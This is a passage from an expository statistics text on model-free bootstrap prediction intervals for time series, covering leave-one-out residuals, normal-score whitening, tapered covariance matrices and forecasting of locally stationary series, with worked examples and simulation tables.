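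For an average like this one, the forecaster can get the same result without refitting for every $t$ by dividing the ordinary residual by one minus the weight of $Y_t$ in its own fit (0.9 in the example). Nonlinear models generally need a separate fit for each $t$. For autoregressions, Wu and Politis delete a single point from the scatter plot of each value against the values before it, so $Y_t$ drops out as a response but remains as a predictor of later values.

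#### Why the principle leads to leave-one-out residuals

Politis showed in 2013 that leave-one-out residuals follow from the model-free principle in regression. Suppose $Y_t = \mu(x_t) + \sigma(x_t)\varepsilon_t$. Let $m_t$ and $M_t$ be estimates of the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$ at $x_t$, computed without $Y_t$, and let $s_t^2 = M_t - m_t^2$. The leave-one-out residual is $r_t = (Y_t - m_t)/s_t$.

Now let $Y_t$ back into its own estimates with a weight $c$ between 0 and 1. The mean becomes $cY_t + (1-c)m_t$ and the mean square becomes $cY_t^2 + (1-c)M_t$. Subtracting the new mean from $Y_t$ leaves $(1-c)(Y_t - m_t)$, and the new variance simplifies to $(1-c)\,[\,s_t^2 + c\,(Y_t-m_t)^2\,]$. The standardized value is therefore

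$$W_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-c}\;r_t}{\sqrt{1+c\,r_t^2}}.$$

Each value of $c$ transforms the data into approximately i.i.d. noise in a different way. With $c = 0$, $W_t$ is the leave-one-out residual. With $c = 0.1$, a leave-one-out residual of 2 becomes 1.60, and $|W_t|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-c)/c} = 3$, however extreme the observation.

Solving for $r_t$ gives $r_t = W_t/\sqrt{1-c-cW_t^2}$. For a new observation, the estimates that leave it out are simply the estimates $m$ and $s$ from all the available data, so the predictive equation is

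$$Y = m + s\,\frac{W}{\sqrt{1-c-cW^2}}.$$

Substituting the recovered value $W_i$ into this equation cancels $c$ and gives the candidate $m + s\,r_i$, so every transformation in the family gives the same candidates. These candidates use leave-one-out residuals. The usual mistake is to standardize with $c > 0$ and then forecast with $m + sW_i$, which inverts the transformation only when $c = 0$.

#### What each correction adds

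We can calculate the coverage exactly in the ten-occasion example, where the record is long enough for the residual quantiles to be accurate. All the intervals have 90% nominal coverage.

| Source of the noise | Without re-estimation | With re-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| True noise distribution | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | 90.2% | 91.7% |

Leave-one-out residuals alone nearly correct the coverage. Adding re-estimation makes the interval slightly too wide, because each residual already contains an estimation error and the algorithm adds another. But the example is easier than real series because it has no bias and a very long record. Wu and Politis recommend using both corrections in short series because intervals with re-estimation alone can still have low coverage.

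The choice between ordinary and leave-one-out residuals stops mattering as the estimates improve. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) proves its theorems only for ordinary residuals, but notes that they also hold for leave-one-out residuals because the two become equal in large samples.

### Recovered noise or its limiting distribution

Step 2 draws from the recovered noise, which makes the procedure a model-free bootstrap (MF). If the transformation has a known target distribution, such as the standard normal, the forecaster can draw from that instead. This version is called the limit model-free bootstrap (LMF) because the distribution of the recovered noise should approach the target as the series gets longer. Wang and Politis give both versions for stationary series, and both use the same re-estimation step.

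MF is safer if the estimated transformation doesn't produce values with the target distribution. Suppose the recovered values are normal but have standard deviation 1.2 instead of 1. An LMF forecaster who draws standard normal noise gets a nominal 90% interval that covers only about 83%, even before any estimation error. MF resamples the recovered values, so its draws have the right spread. Neither version preserves any dependence left in the noise. MF is also the only option when the target distribution is unknown, as in an autoregression whose noise could have any distribution.

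LMF has the advantage in the tails. From 100 recovered values, MF can never draw anything more extreme than the largest and smallest of them. LMF also avoids the shrinkage that comes from fitting. Wu and Politis describe a smooth estimate of the conditional distribution function in which every observation contributes a small rising curve rather than a jump. If the curve is symmetric, $Y_t$ contributes exactly 1/2 to the estimate at its own position. With a weight $w$ on $Y_t$, the recovered uniform value is

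$$\hat U_t = \tfrac{1}{2}w + (1-w)\,\hat U_t^{(t)},$$

where $\hat U_t^{(t)}$ is the leave-one-out value. For $w = 0.1$, all the recovered values lie between 0.05 and 0.95, while a true uniform variable falls outside that range 10% of the time. Drawing uniform noise directly removes the problem, and so does using MF with leave-one-out values.

Another advantage of LMF is that it never uses the recovered noise. Wu and Politis observe that the forecaster therefore needs only the map from noise to data, which helps when an estimated map is hard to invert. The drawback is that the forecaster may have no recovered noise to check.

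### Pertinent intervals

The plug-in interval is asymptotically valid whenever the estimates are consistent, because the estimation error $e$ shrinks to zero as the record grows. In the example with known noise, coverage rises from 88.3% with ten similar occasions to 89.8% with 100 and 89.98% with 1,000. An interval can therefore be asymptotically valid whether or not it accounts for estimation error.

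In his 2015 book Politis introduced a stricter requirement and called intervals that meet it pertinent. Wu and Politis state it as four conditions:

- The real forecast error splits into $\varepsilon + e$, and the artificial one into $\varepsilon^* + e^*$.
- The distribution of $\varepsilon^*$, given the data, approaches that of $\varepsilon$.
- For some sequence $a_n$ that grows to infinity, $a_n e$ and $a_n e^*$ approach the same distribution, which is not concentrated at a single point.
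- $\varepsilon$ is independent of $e$, and $\varepsilon^*$ is independent of $e^*$ given the data.

The third condition multiplies the estimation error by $a_n$ so that it does not vanish in the limit. With $k$ similar occasions, $e$ has variance $1/k$, so $\sqrt k\,e$ has variance 1 however large $k$ becomes. The plug-in interval fails this condition because its $e^*$ is zero and stays zero after any magnification. Re-estimation in step 3 produces an $e^*$ of the right size.

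In *Model-free Bootstrap and Conformal Prediction in Regression*, Wang and Politis (2021) compare plug-in quantile, conformal and model-free bootstrap prediction intervals for independent pairs $(X,Y)$. They prove that all three are asymptotically valid at a given value of $X$, but only the bootstrap interval captures the variability of the estimates. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the bootstrap interval has better finite-sample coverage at a given $X$ than the plug-in interval, but they rely on simulations to compare it with conformal intervals.

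The finite-sample advantage depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Wu and Politis assume that adding a small independent normal error makes the tails heavier, which holds if the density is smooth and convex far from the centre. If the noise is uniform, its density is flat at the 5% and 95% quantiles, so $f'(q) = 0$ in the approximation for lost coverage, and a small estimation error barely reduces coverage.

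Even pertinent intervals are affected by the bias of a kernel estimate, which flattens peaks and fills in troughs by an amount that depends on the curvature of the true function. The artificial series comes from an estimated function, whose curvature is much less accurate than its values, so re-estimation reproduces the bias only roughly. Forecasters can make the bias small relative to the random part of the error by using a bandwidth somewhat smaller than the one that minimizes the total error. They can also use one bandwidth to generate the artificial series and another to re-estimate the function.

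A pertinent interval's 90% coverage is an average over possible records, so its coverage for the particular record the forecaster holds can be higher or lower. In the ten-occasion example with known noise, the interval with re-estimation extends 1.73 either side of the forecast. It covers the next value 91.6% of the time if the average of the ten values equals the true mean, but only 87.7% if the average is off by 0.5. In a linear regression with a large sample, an interval from resampled residuals has about an even chance of covering less than its target for the sample in hand, mainly because the estimated noise quantiles are as likely to be too close together as too far apart.

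## Stationary series made normal and then uncorrelated

The resampling algorithm requires a transformation that the forecaster can estimate from one record. For stationary series, Wang and Politis estimate one in two stages. The first converts each value to a normal score, the standard normal value at the same percentile, and the second removes the correlation between the scores. Das and Politis take the same approach for series whose distribution drifts.

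### From the data to the noise and back

In a stationary series every value has the same distribution function $F$. The transformation takes four steps:

1. Estimate $F$. The simplest estimate, $\hat F(y)$, is the share of observations at or below $y$. A kernel estimate smooths out the jumps in this function.
2. Compute the normal scores $\hat Z_t = \Phi^{-1}(\hat F(Y_t))$.
3. Estimate the autocovariances of the scores and arrange them in an $n \times n$ matrix $\hat\Sigma$, with the lag-$|i-j|$ autocovariance in row $i$ and column $j$.
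4. Factor the matrix as $\hat\Sigma = CC^\top$, where $C$ has zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky factor), and compute the noise $\hat\varepsilon = C^{-1}\hat Z$.

To return from noise to data, the forecaster multiplies by $C$, applies $\Phi$, and then applies $\hat F^{-1}$.

The third step is the hardest because $n$ observations have to supply $n$ autocovariances. The estimate at lag $n-1$ uses a single product, $\hat Z_1 \hat Z_n$. Wang and Politis therefore use a tapered estimate,

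$$\hat\sigma(k) = \kappa(k/l)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}\hat Z_t \hat Z_{t+k},$$

in which the weight $\kappa$ is 1 up to lag $l$ and then falls in a straight line to 0 at lag $2l$. With $l = 5$, the first five lags count in full, lag 8 has a weight of 0.4, and everything from lag 10 onwards is zero. Tapering discards any real correlation at long lags, but it also discards a large amount of estimation error.

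If the scores are jointly normal, the next one is normal given the past. Let $s$ be the vector of autocovariances between the next score and the observed ones. The mean and variance of the next score are

$$\mu = s^\top \Sigma^{-1} Z, \qquad v = 1 - s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s,$$

and the predictive quantile of $Y_{n+1}$ at probability $p$ is $F^{-1}\big(\Phi(\mu + \sqrt v\,\Phi^{-1}(p))\big)$. The forecaster replaces $F$, $\Sigma$ and $s$ by their estimates, and then accounts for the estimation error by resampling and re-estimating both stages.

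### The exponential of an autoregression

Let $W_t$ be a Gaussian autoregression with variance 1 and lag correlation 0.5, and suppose the forecaster observes only $Y_t = e^{W_t}$. The latest value is $e \approx 2.72$. In a long record, about 84.1% of the values are at or below this one, so its score is $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) = 1$. The forecaster gets this score from the ranking alone, without knowing that $Y_t$ is the exponential of $W_t$.

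The next score is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. Its median, 0.5, converts to a median of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ for $Y_{n+1}$. The 95% range for the score, from −1.20 to 2.20, converts to a prediction interval from 0.30 to 9.0. The predictive mean is $e^{0.5 + 0.75/2} = 2.40$.

A forecaster could instead fit a straight line that predicts each $Y$ from the previous one. The line gives 2.05, with a standard error of 2.00, so the usual 95% interval runs from −1.87 to 5.97, although the series is never negative. Intervals built this way cover the next value 99% of the time after a value of $1/e$, 93% after $e$ and 89% after $e^2$. The normal-score interval widens as the latest value rises, and its coverage is 95% in all three cases if the transformation is known.

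### Two repairs

The share of observations at or below the largest one is 1, and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. For their proofs, Wang and Politis cap the scores at $\pm c$ and let $c$ grow slowly with the sample size. In practice, they change the 1 to $(n-1)/n$. With 100 observations, this gives the largest value a score of 2.33, the same as the second largest. The kernel estimate does not need this adjustment. It can also generate values between the observed ones, while the inverse of the unsmoothed estimate returns only observed values. Wang and Politis recommend the kernel estimate for small samples and the faster unsmoothed one for large samples.

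The second problem is that a tapered matrix may not be a possible covariance matrix. Suppose the scores follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.6, and the forecaster sets $l = 1$. The tapered matrix has 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 next to it and zeros elsewhere. With this matrix, the alternating sum $Z_1 - Z_2 + Z_3 - \dots - Z_{10}$ would have variance $10 - 2 \times 9 \times 0.6 = -0.8$. A matrix that implies a negative variance has no Cholesky factor, so the fourth step fails.

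*High-dimensional autocovariance matrices and optimal linear prediction* (McMurry and Politis, 2015) compares four ways to fix this. One is to shrink the matrix towards that of white noise by multiplying every off-diagonal entry by the same number below 1. In the example, multiplying by 0.8 reduces 0.6 to 0.48, and the variance of the alternating sum becomes 1.36. The shrunken matrix still has a single value for each lag, so the forecaster can easily extend it to include the next observation. The repair is rarely necessary in large samples, because under the theory's assumptions the tapered matrix is valid with probability tending to 1.

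#### Is tapering worth it?

The repairs make the matrix usable, but not necessarily good for forecasting. Hyndman (2015), in *Discussion of “High-dimensional autocovariance matrices and optimal linear prediction”*, found that forecasts from tapered matrices did worse than fairly simple autoregressions. McMurry and Politis (2015), in *Rejoinder of “High-dimensional autocovariance matrices and optimal linear prediction”*, then tested the whitening step as a model-free forecast in its own right, without normal scores. These are some of the root mean squared errors of its one-step forecasts:

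| Series | Whitening with a tapered matrix | Fitted autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, coefficient 0.5, 200 values | 1.007 | 1.022 |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.5, 200 values | 1.030 | 1.009 |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.9, 200 values | 1.085 | 1.009 |
| Real series from the M3 forecasting competition | 0.981 | 0.836 |

Tapering suits a moving average, whose correlations stop after a few lags. Among the simulated series, it does worst on those whose correlations fade slowly. The autoregression was also clearly the best method on the real data, and McMurry and Politis suggest that its advantage in short series may come from using only a few recent values.

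A forecaster can keep the normal scores and change only the estimate of the covariance matrix, using the covariances implied by a fitted autoregression. These always form a valid matrix, so they need no correction. In McMurry and Politis's simulations, this matrix had a smaller average error than the tapered one for an autoregression with coefficient 0.9 (8.6 against 9.4). For a moving average with coefficient 0.9, its average error was more than four times that of the tapered matrix (1.29 against 0.29).

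### When the scores are jointly normal

Whitening gives independent noise only if the scores are jointly normal, and Wang and Politis identify the series for which they are. For smooth distributions, they prove that the scores are jointly normal if and only if

$$Y_t = f(W_t),$$

where $W_t$ is a stationary Gaussian series and $f$ is a fixed smooth function.

If the scores are jointly normal, then $Y_t = F^{-1}(\Phi(Z_t))$ is a function of a Gaussian series. Conversely, suppose $Y_t = f(W_t)$. The score $Z_t = \Phi^{-1}(F(f(W_t)))$ is then normal and a smooth function of one normal variable. Mase proved in 1977 that such a function must be linear. The scores are therefore linear functions of the $W_t$, so they are jointly normal.

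The function $f$ must therefore be monotone, because apart from a linear change of its argument it equals $F^{-1}(\Phi(\cdot))$, which is increasing. The exponential is monotone, but the square is not. If $Y_t = W_t^2$, then $W_t = 1$ and $W_t = -1$ both give the score 0.475, and the score falls to minus infinity as $W_t$ approaches zero. Each score is still standard normal, but the map from $W_t$ to the score is not smooth, so the proof does not apply and the scores are not jointly normal when the $W_t$ are correlated.

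#### What the theory assumes and proves

The theory requires the distribution of each value to have a positive, continuous density, which rules out discrete data and distributions with gaps. It also requires the Gaussian series to have no perfectly predictable part, such as an exact cycle, and its variation to be spread over all frequencies, with none dominating or vanishing.

Wang and Politis treat today's value as a function of all the noise up to today. They define short-range dependence by how much today's value typically changes if the noise from $m$ or more steps ago is replaced with fresh draws. This change must shrink quickly as $m$ grows. In a Gaussian autoregression with variance 1 and coefficient 0.5, it is only about 0.0014 at $m = 10$. Long-memory series violate this condition.

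If the slope of $f$ never gets close to zero, assuming short-range dependence for $Y_t$ is enough. The exponential is nearly flat for very negative arguments, so in that case the alternative is to assume that the Gaussian series has short-range dependence and that $f$ preserves it.

Under these assumptions, the estimated transformation converges to the true one, and the quantiles of the artificial forecast errors converge to the true quantiles. Therefore, for both MF and LMF, the coverage given the observed history of a one-step interval tends to its target. The proof also requires the forecast error to have a continuous distribution given the past. Wang and Politis expect the result to extend to longer horizons but prove it only for one step.

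The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its conditions on the taper are strict. Together, the conditions on $l$ and the cap $c$ require $l$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million observations. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and a wider taper may work well in practice.

### Hermite formulas for the mean

The predictive median needs only one conversion from the normal scale, but the mean requires an integral over the next score, which Wang and Politis compute by simulation. If the forecaster knows the function that converts scores to data, an expansion in polynomials gives the mean directly. *Forecasting Transformed Series* (1976) made early use of such expansions for Gaussian series.

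McElroy and Das (2020), in *Nonlinear prediction via Hermite transformation*, derive the general formula. Write $Y_t = g(Z_t)$ with $Z_t$ standard normal, and expand $g$ as

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} J_k H_k(x), \qquad J_k = E[g(Z)H_k(Z)].$$

The $H_k$ are the normalized Hermite polynomials, which begin $H_0 = 1$, $H_1 = x$ and $H_2 = (x^2-1)/\sqrt2$. When $x$ is standard normal, different polynomials in the list are uncorrelated. Let $\hat Z$ be the forecast of the next score and $V$ its error variance. McElroy and Das's formulas for the predictive mean and its mean squared error then simplify to

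$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} J_k (1-V)^{k/2} H_k\!\left(\frac{\hat Z}{\sqrt{1-V}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} J_k^2\big(1-(1-V)^k\big).$$

In the exponential example, $\hat Z = 0.5$, $V = 0.75$ and $J_k = e^{1/2}/\sqrt{k!}$. The constant term is 1.65, adding the linear term gives 2.47, and the sum up to $k = 5$ is 2.40, which agrees with the exact answer. The mean squared error is 3.90, compared with 4.67 (the variance) for a forecaster who ignores the past. The second formula also shows that the higher-order parts of $g$ are harder to predict. Here the past explains 25% of the variance for the linear part, 6% for the quadratic part and less than 2% for the cubic part.

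McElroy and Das compared the best forecast with the best linear one for transformed Gaussian moving averages, using 100 past values and leaving out estimation error. With a coefficient of 0.8, the linear forecast's mean squared error was 16% higher for the exponential (3.93 against 3.37) but only 3% higher for a logistic curve, which is nearly straight over most of the range of the Gaussian values. With a coefficient of 0.2, the difference for the exponential was below 1%. They also report an 11% difference for the square, but their formula uses the sign of each past Gaussian value. A forecaster who sees only the squares doesn't know those signs, so the achievable gain is smaller.

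### Series outside the class

The same expansion reveals a serious restriction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores $Z_t$ and $Z_{t+k}$. McElroy and Das use the formula

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t+k}) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} J_j^2 \rho^j.$$

The derivative of the covariance with respect to $\rho$ is $E[g'(Z_t)\,g'(Z_{t+k})]$, which is positive because $g$ is increasing. The covariance is zero at $\rho = 0$ and rises with $\rho$, so it is zero only there. If $Y_t$ has no autocorrelation at any lag, then neither do the scores. Jointly normal scores that are uncorrelated are independent, and so are the data computed from them.

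In this class, zero correlation implies independence, so a series that is uncorrelated but dependent cannot be a monotone function of a Gaussian series. Financial returns are the most important example, since they are close to uncorrelated but their volatility changes over time.

Suppose daily returns are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5% on calm days and 2% on turbulent days. A fifth of the days are turbulent, and they come in long spells. The sign of each return is random, so the normal scores are uncorrelated, as in the product series $\varepsilon_t\varepsilon_{t-1}$. Whitening therefore changes almost nothing, and the method forecasts the historical distribution every day, with a 95% interval of about ±2.3%. That interval covers 95% of returns on average, but it contains nearly every return on calm days, when ±1% would be enough, and only 75% on turbulent days. The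 squared scores are correlated, but the transformation cannot use that correlation.

A forecaster interested only in the size of the next return could apply the method to absolute returns, which are correlated over time. Absolute returns may come closer to satisfying the method's assumptions, but this is not guaranteed.

Correlated series can fall outside the class too. A stationary Gaussian series has the same joint distributions when time runs backwards, because its covariances depend only on the distance between two times. Applying the same function to every value preserves this property. River flow lacks it because flow rises quickly after rain and then falls slowly.

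For series within the class, the autocorrelations of the data decay at the same rate as those of the Gaussian series at long lags. *Preisach models of hysteresis driven by Markovian input processes* (2017) derives this from the fact that $J_1$ is never zero for a monotone transformation. A forecaster can therefore use the data's autocorrelations to judge how long the memory of the scores is.

### Simulated coverage

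Wang and Politis tested the method on three series, each made by applying a function to a Gaussian series. The Gaussian series were a first-order moving average with coefficient −0.5, an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, and a moving average of order 30. The function was increasing but jumped from 0 to 0.1 at zero, so the simulations also tested the method slightly outside the theorem's assumptions.

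They compared it with the block bootstrap and the autoregressive-sieve bootstrap, which fits an autoregression whose order is chosen from the data and resamples its residuals. They used the block bootstrap only for confidence intervals because it does not produce a next value. The next table gives the coverage of 95% confidence intervals over 1,000 simulated series, first with 100 observations and then with 2,000. Both model-free versions use the kernel estimate of $F$.

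| Quantity and series | MF | LMF | Block | Autoregressive sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, first-order moving average | 92.1% → 94.8% | 92.3% → 93.9% | 90.4% → 95.0% | 94.0% → 95.6% |
| Mean, autoregression | 91.4% → 93.7% | 88.5% → 94.4% | 85.2% → 93.0% | 90.6% → 94.2% |
| Mean, moving average of order 30 | 87.9% → 93.3% | 86.9% → 93.1% | 82.2% → 91.4% | 83.6% → 92.2% |
| Lag-1 autocovariance, autoregression | 75.0% → 94.6% | 92.2% → 93.4% | 82.3% → 91.5% | 88.3% → 95.5% |
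| Lag-2 autocovariance, moving average of order 30 | 76.9% → 94.1% | 77.7% → 93.8% | 64.0% → 89.4% | 69.4% → 86.1% |

The model-free methods have the clearest advantage in the last row, where the sieve's coverage levels off near 86%. The sieve reproduces the means and covariances of a series, but the variability of an estimated autocovariance also depends on fourth moments. When a series is a function of a Gaussian series, that function and the covariances of the scores determine all the moments, so the model-free bootstrap reproduces the fourth moments too. The sieve did better for the lag-1 autocovariance of the first-order moving average, where its coverage with 100 observations was 94.3%, compared with 89.6% for LMF and 82.0% for MF.

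The differences are much smaller for one-step prediction intervals. Here is their coverage with 100 and then 500 observations:

| Series | MF | LMF | Autoregressive sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order moving average | 95.0% → 91.8% | 94.1% → 93.0% | 94.4% → 93.2% |
| Autoregression | 93.6% → 93.2% | 90.2% → 92.8% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Moving average of order 30 | 93.8% → 94.8% | 91.8% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 93.0% |

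With 1,000 simulated series, each coverage estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and Wang and Politis used only 250 bootstrap replications per series, so the results do not show which method is best. The results also measure only average coverage over all histories. Comparing coverage after high and low values would better test the normal scores.

### Several series at once

*Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* extends the construction to $d$ series observed together, such as the returns of several stocks. Each series is its own monotone function of one component of a jointly Gaussian vector series. The forecaster computes normal scores separately for each series, stacks all $nd$ scores into one vector, and whitens them together. For two series of 500 values each, the covariance matrix has 1,000 rows and consists of $2 \times 2$ blocks, each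 containing the covariances within and between the series at one lag. Tapering shrinks the blocks at long lags.

The forecaster draws $d$ new noise values and transforms them back, which gives a prediction region instead of an interval. For two series, the region is a disc around the point forecast if the forecaster measures the error vector by its ordinary length, and a square if the forecaster uses the largest single error instead. Wang and Politis prove that the region's coverage tends to its target for any fixed number of series, under assumptions similar to those for one series. In simulations with two series and 100 to 500 observations, coverage approached 95% as the samples grew.

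This model is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian copula. A copula is the joint distribution of several variables after the probability integral transform has made each one uniform, so it describes their dependence separately from their individual distributions. Monotone functions leave the copula unchanged, so the data have the same copula as the Gaussian series. Wang and Politis also propose a more flexible model in which the function for each series can depend on the current values of the series listed before it. The forecaster must then estimate conditional distribution functions, which is practical only for a few series. The validity theorem does not cover this version.

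The multivariate method can also produce a joint band for the next $h$ values of a single series by treating each stretch of $h$ consecutive values as one vector. The simple alternative is to combine separate intervals with higher coverage, such as five 99% intervals for a 95% band over five days. Their joint coverage is 95.1% if the days are independent, but it rises towards 99% as the dependence strengthens, which makes the band wider than necessary for 95%.

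Wang and Politis tested these bands on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Tesla and GameStop from January 2018 to August 2021, and compared them with bands from a bootstrap based on a GARCH model. Both methods covered less than the intended 95%. They performed about equally over two and three days, but the GARCH bands were better over five. Wang and Politis attribute the shortfall partly to returns not being stationary, and the GARCH advantage to a more efficient search for parameters. The restriction to functions of a Gaussian series is another likely cause, because a GARCH model can widen its band after a turbulent week and the normal-score method largely cannot. The evidence is limited because each stock supplied fewer than 200 separate five-day periods.

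## Series whose distribution drifts over time

Normal scores for a stationary series come from a single distribution function estimated from the whole record. A single distribution is rarely plausible for a century of temperatures or a decade of stock returns. But if the distribution changes slowly, recent observations still describe the current distribution well.

### Local stationarity

A series is locally stationary if every short stretch of it is approximately stationary. *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014) makes this precise by rescaling time to run from 0 to 1. For each point $u$ on that scale, there must be a strictly stationary series that stays close to the observed one near $u$, and this stationary series can vary with $u$.

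Dahlhaus (2011), in *Locally Stationary Processes*, explains the idea with an autoregression whose coefficient follows a smooth curve:

$$Y_t = \varphi(t/n)\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Near time $un$, an AR(1) series of length $n$ with coefficient $\varphi(t/n)$ at time $t$ behaves like an ordinary AR(1) with constant coefficient $\varphi(u)$, and the two series differ by an amount of order $|t/n - u| + 1/n$. If the coefficient rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 1,000 days, it changes by 0.02 in any 50 days. *Towards a general theory for non-linear locally stationary processes* (2017) extends this kind of approximation to nonlinear series.

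The rescaling makes large-sample theory possible. A quadratic in $t$ may fit the coefficient well over the observed record, but it leaves the range from −1 to 1 as $t$ tends to infinity, so theory about that limit has no bearing on the observed data. In rescaled time, a larger $n$ means more observations of each part of the same curve, so estimates can converge. Dahlhaus concedes that this does not describe how the series physically develops. New observations extend a real record into the future, so ten more years of data will not add any from today's distribution.

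### Why removing a trend is not enough

The usual treatment of a drifting series is the model

$$Y_t = \mu(t) + \sigma(t)\,W_t,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change smoothly and $W_t$ is stationary. The forecaster subtracts the estimated trend, divides by the estimated scale, and forecasts what remains. As *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* points out, this works only if nothing else about the series drifts.

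Suppose the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1, while the shape changes from a normal distribution to that of an exponential variable minus 1, which has a long right tail. Detrending or rescaling the series would not remove this drift. A 90% interval of ±1.645, learned from the early data, will eventually have 7.1% of values above it and none below. The correct equal-tailed 90% interval will then be −0.95 to 2.00.

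Correlation can drift too. If every value is standard normal but the lag-1 correlation rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the record, the average correlation is 0.45. When the last value is 2, a forecaster who predicts the next value from it alone, using the average correlation, centres the forecast on 0.9 instead of 1.8 and makes the interval about twice as wide as necessary.

### A separate distribution function for each time

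Das and Politis replace the additive model by $Y_t = f_t(W_t)$, where $W_t$ is a stationary Gaussian series and the function $f_t$ changes slowly with time. The additive model is the special case in which $f_t$ is a straight line. The forecaster estimates the distribution function at each time $t$ from the data before it:

$$\hat D_t(y) = \sum_{i<t} w_i\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i \le y\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{Y_i \le y\}$ equals 1 if $Y_i \le y$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are larger for recent observations, so the estimate is a weighted share of recent values at or below $y$. The remaining steps follow the stationary method, except that the forecaster computes the normal score at each time $t$ with $\hat D_t$ and uses $\hat D_{n+1}$ to convert the next score back to the original scale.

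In the earlier example of waiting times at a counter, the normal scores follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5. If the mean wait drifts from 10 to 15 minutes, a wait of 20 minutes has a score of 0.63 instead of 1.10, because it is less unusual than before. The drift raises the median forecast for the next wait from 12.3 to 14.7 minutes, and the upper end of the 90% range from 37 to 48 minutes.

Das and Politis argue that the limit version, which draws standard normal noise, is very robust. They reason that it needs the distribution function only at time $n+1$, so outliers and change points outside the window cannot affect the forecast. They cannot affect the distribution function, but the predictive equation also uses past scores and their covariances, so the forecast is fully protected only if those also come from recent data.

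#### When the correlation drifts

This construction lets the distribution of each value drift but uses one set of autocovariances for all the scores. Das and Politis suggest checking this assumption by comparing autocorrelations across different parts of the record. If the autocorrelations differ, Das and Politis propose grouping neighbouring values into overlapping blocks of length $m$, applying the Rosenblatt transformation within each block, and whitening the resulting vectors. Because the blocks overlap, 1,000 observations give 1,998 noise values when $m=2$, but no smooth transformation can make 1,998 independent continuous values out of 1,000. Blocks that do not overlap would avoid this problem.

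Linear forecasting methods deal with drifting correlation more directly. One method fits an autoregression to the most recent segment. *Prediction in locally stationary time series* (2020) constructs a best linear predictor without fitting an autoregression. In *Automatic Locally Stationary Time Series Forecasting*, Killick, Knight and Nason (2025) apply an automatic method to the UK's gross value added, a measure of economic output.

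### Forecasting from the edge of the data

The forecaster needs the distribution at time $n+1$, but all the data come earlier. In the middle of a record, a local average can use values from equally far on both sides, so if values are rising steadily, the low earlier ones and the high later ones balance out. At the end of the record there are no later values, so the average lags behind the drift. Statisticians call this a boundary problem.

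A standard remedy is local linear estimation, which fits a straight line within the window and extends it to the time of interest. Suppose the values were 9 and 11 on day 1, and 11 and 13 on day 2. The daily averages are 10 and 12, so the line gives 14 for day 3. This is equivalent to giving each day 1 value a weight of −0.5 and each day 2 value a weight of 1. Negative weights are acceptable when estimating an average, but they can make an estimated distribution function invalid. Here the estimated probability of a value of 10 or less is −0.5.

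Bruce Hansen proposed setting negative weights to zero in 2004. Das and Politis (2017), in *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points*, object that the negative weights are what makes extrapolation possible. They keep them at first and then correct the resulting function so that it never decreases, in either of two ways. The density version sets the negative parts of the estimated density to zero and rescales the rest. The running-maximum version replaces the distribution function at each $y$ by its highest value so far. With very little smoothing, the four values above give these estimates for day 3:

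| Estimator | Probability of 9 | Probability of 11 | Probability of 13 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local constant (equal weights) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 11 |
| Hansen's correction | 0% | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| Monotone, density version | 0% | 33% | 67% | 12.3 |
| Monotone, running maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 13 |

The two monotone versions clearly differ in this example, although Das and Politis describe them as equivalent. Neither reaches 14, because a distribution built from past values cannot put probability far beyond the largest of them. The corrections disappear in large samples, where the estimated density becomes positive everywhere it should be.

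In one of their simulations, they compared the estimators over 500 series, each with a sine-wave trend, 1,001 time points and independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. At the boundary, with the best window for each method, the mean squared forecast error was 0.0126 for local constant estimation, 0.0123 with Hansen's correction and 0.0113 with the monotone correction. In the interior, all three had an error of 0.0097. The uncorrected local linear forecast of the mean had a slightly lower boundary error, 0.0108, but it does not supply a distribution. At a wide bandwidth of 100, the monotone correction had a bias of −0.067, compared with −0.195 for local constant estimation and −0.002 for uncorrected local linear estimation.

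The forecaster must use the same one-sided method at every earlier time, even where later data are available. Otherwise the scores from the middle of the record would have different properties from the latest ones, and the forecaster could not treat all the scores as one stationary series.

### Choosing the window

Choosing the window's length involves the same trade-off between bias and random error as choosing the matching distance for a Markov series. Let $b$ be the window's length as a fraction of the record. A local average at the end of the record has a bias of order $b$, so the best window is $b = n^{-1/3}$, with an error of the same order. A local line removes the bias from steady drift and leaves only a bias of order $b^2$ from curvature. Its best window is $b = n^{-1/5}$, with an error of order $n^{-2/5}$, the same rates as for matching on one lag. Ignoring constants, with 1,000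 observations the local line uses a window of about 250 values instead of 100 and has an error of 0.063 instead of 0.10.

Dahlhaus shows that, for local autoregressive estimates in the interior of the record, the best window does not depend on how the forecaster rescales time. The record length cancels in these formulas, so the best window depends only on the variability of the estimate and the curvature per time step. Doubling the curvature shortens the best window by about a quarter. But the forecaster does not know the curvature, and in 2011 Dahlhaus called choosing the window adaptively from the data an unsolved problem.

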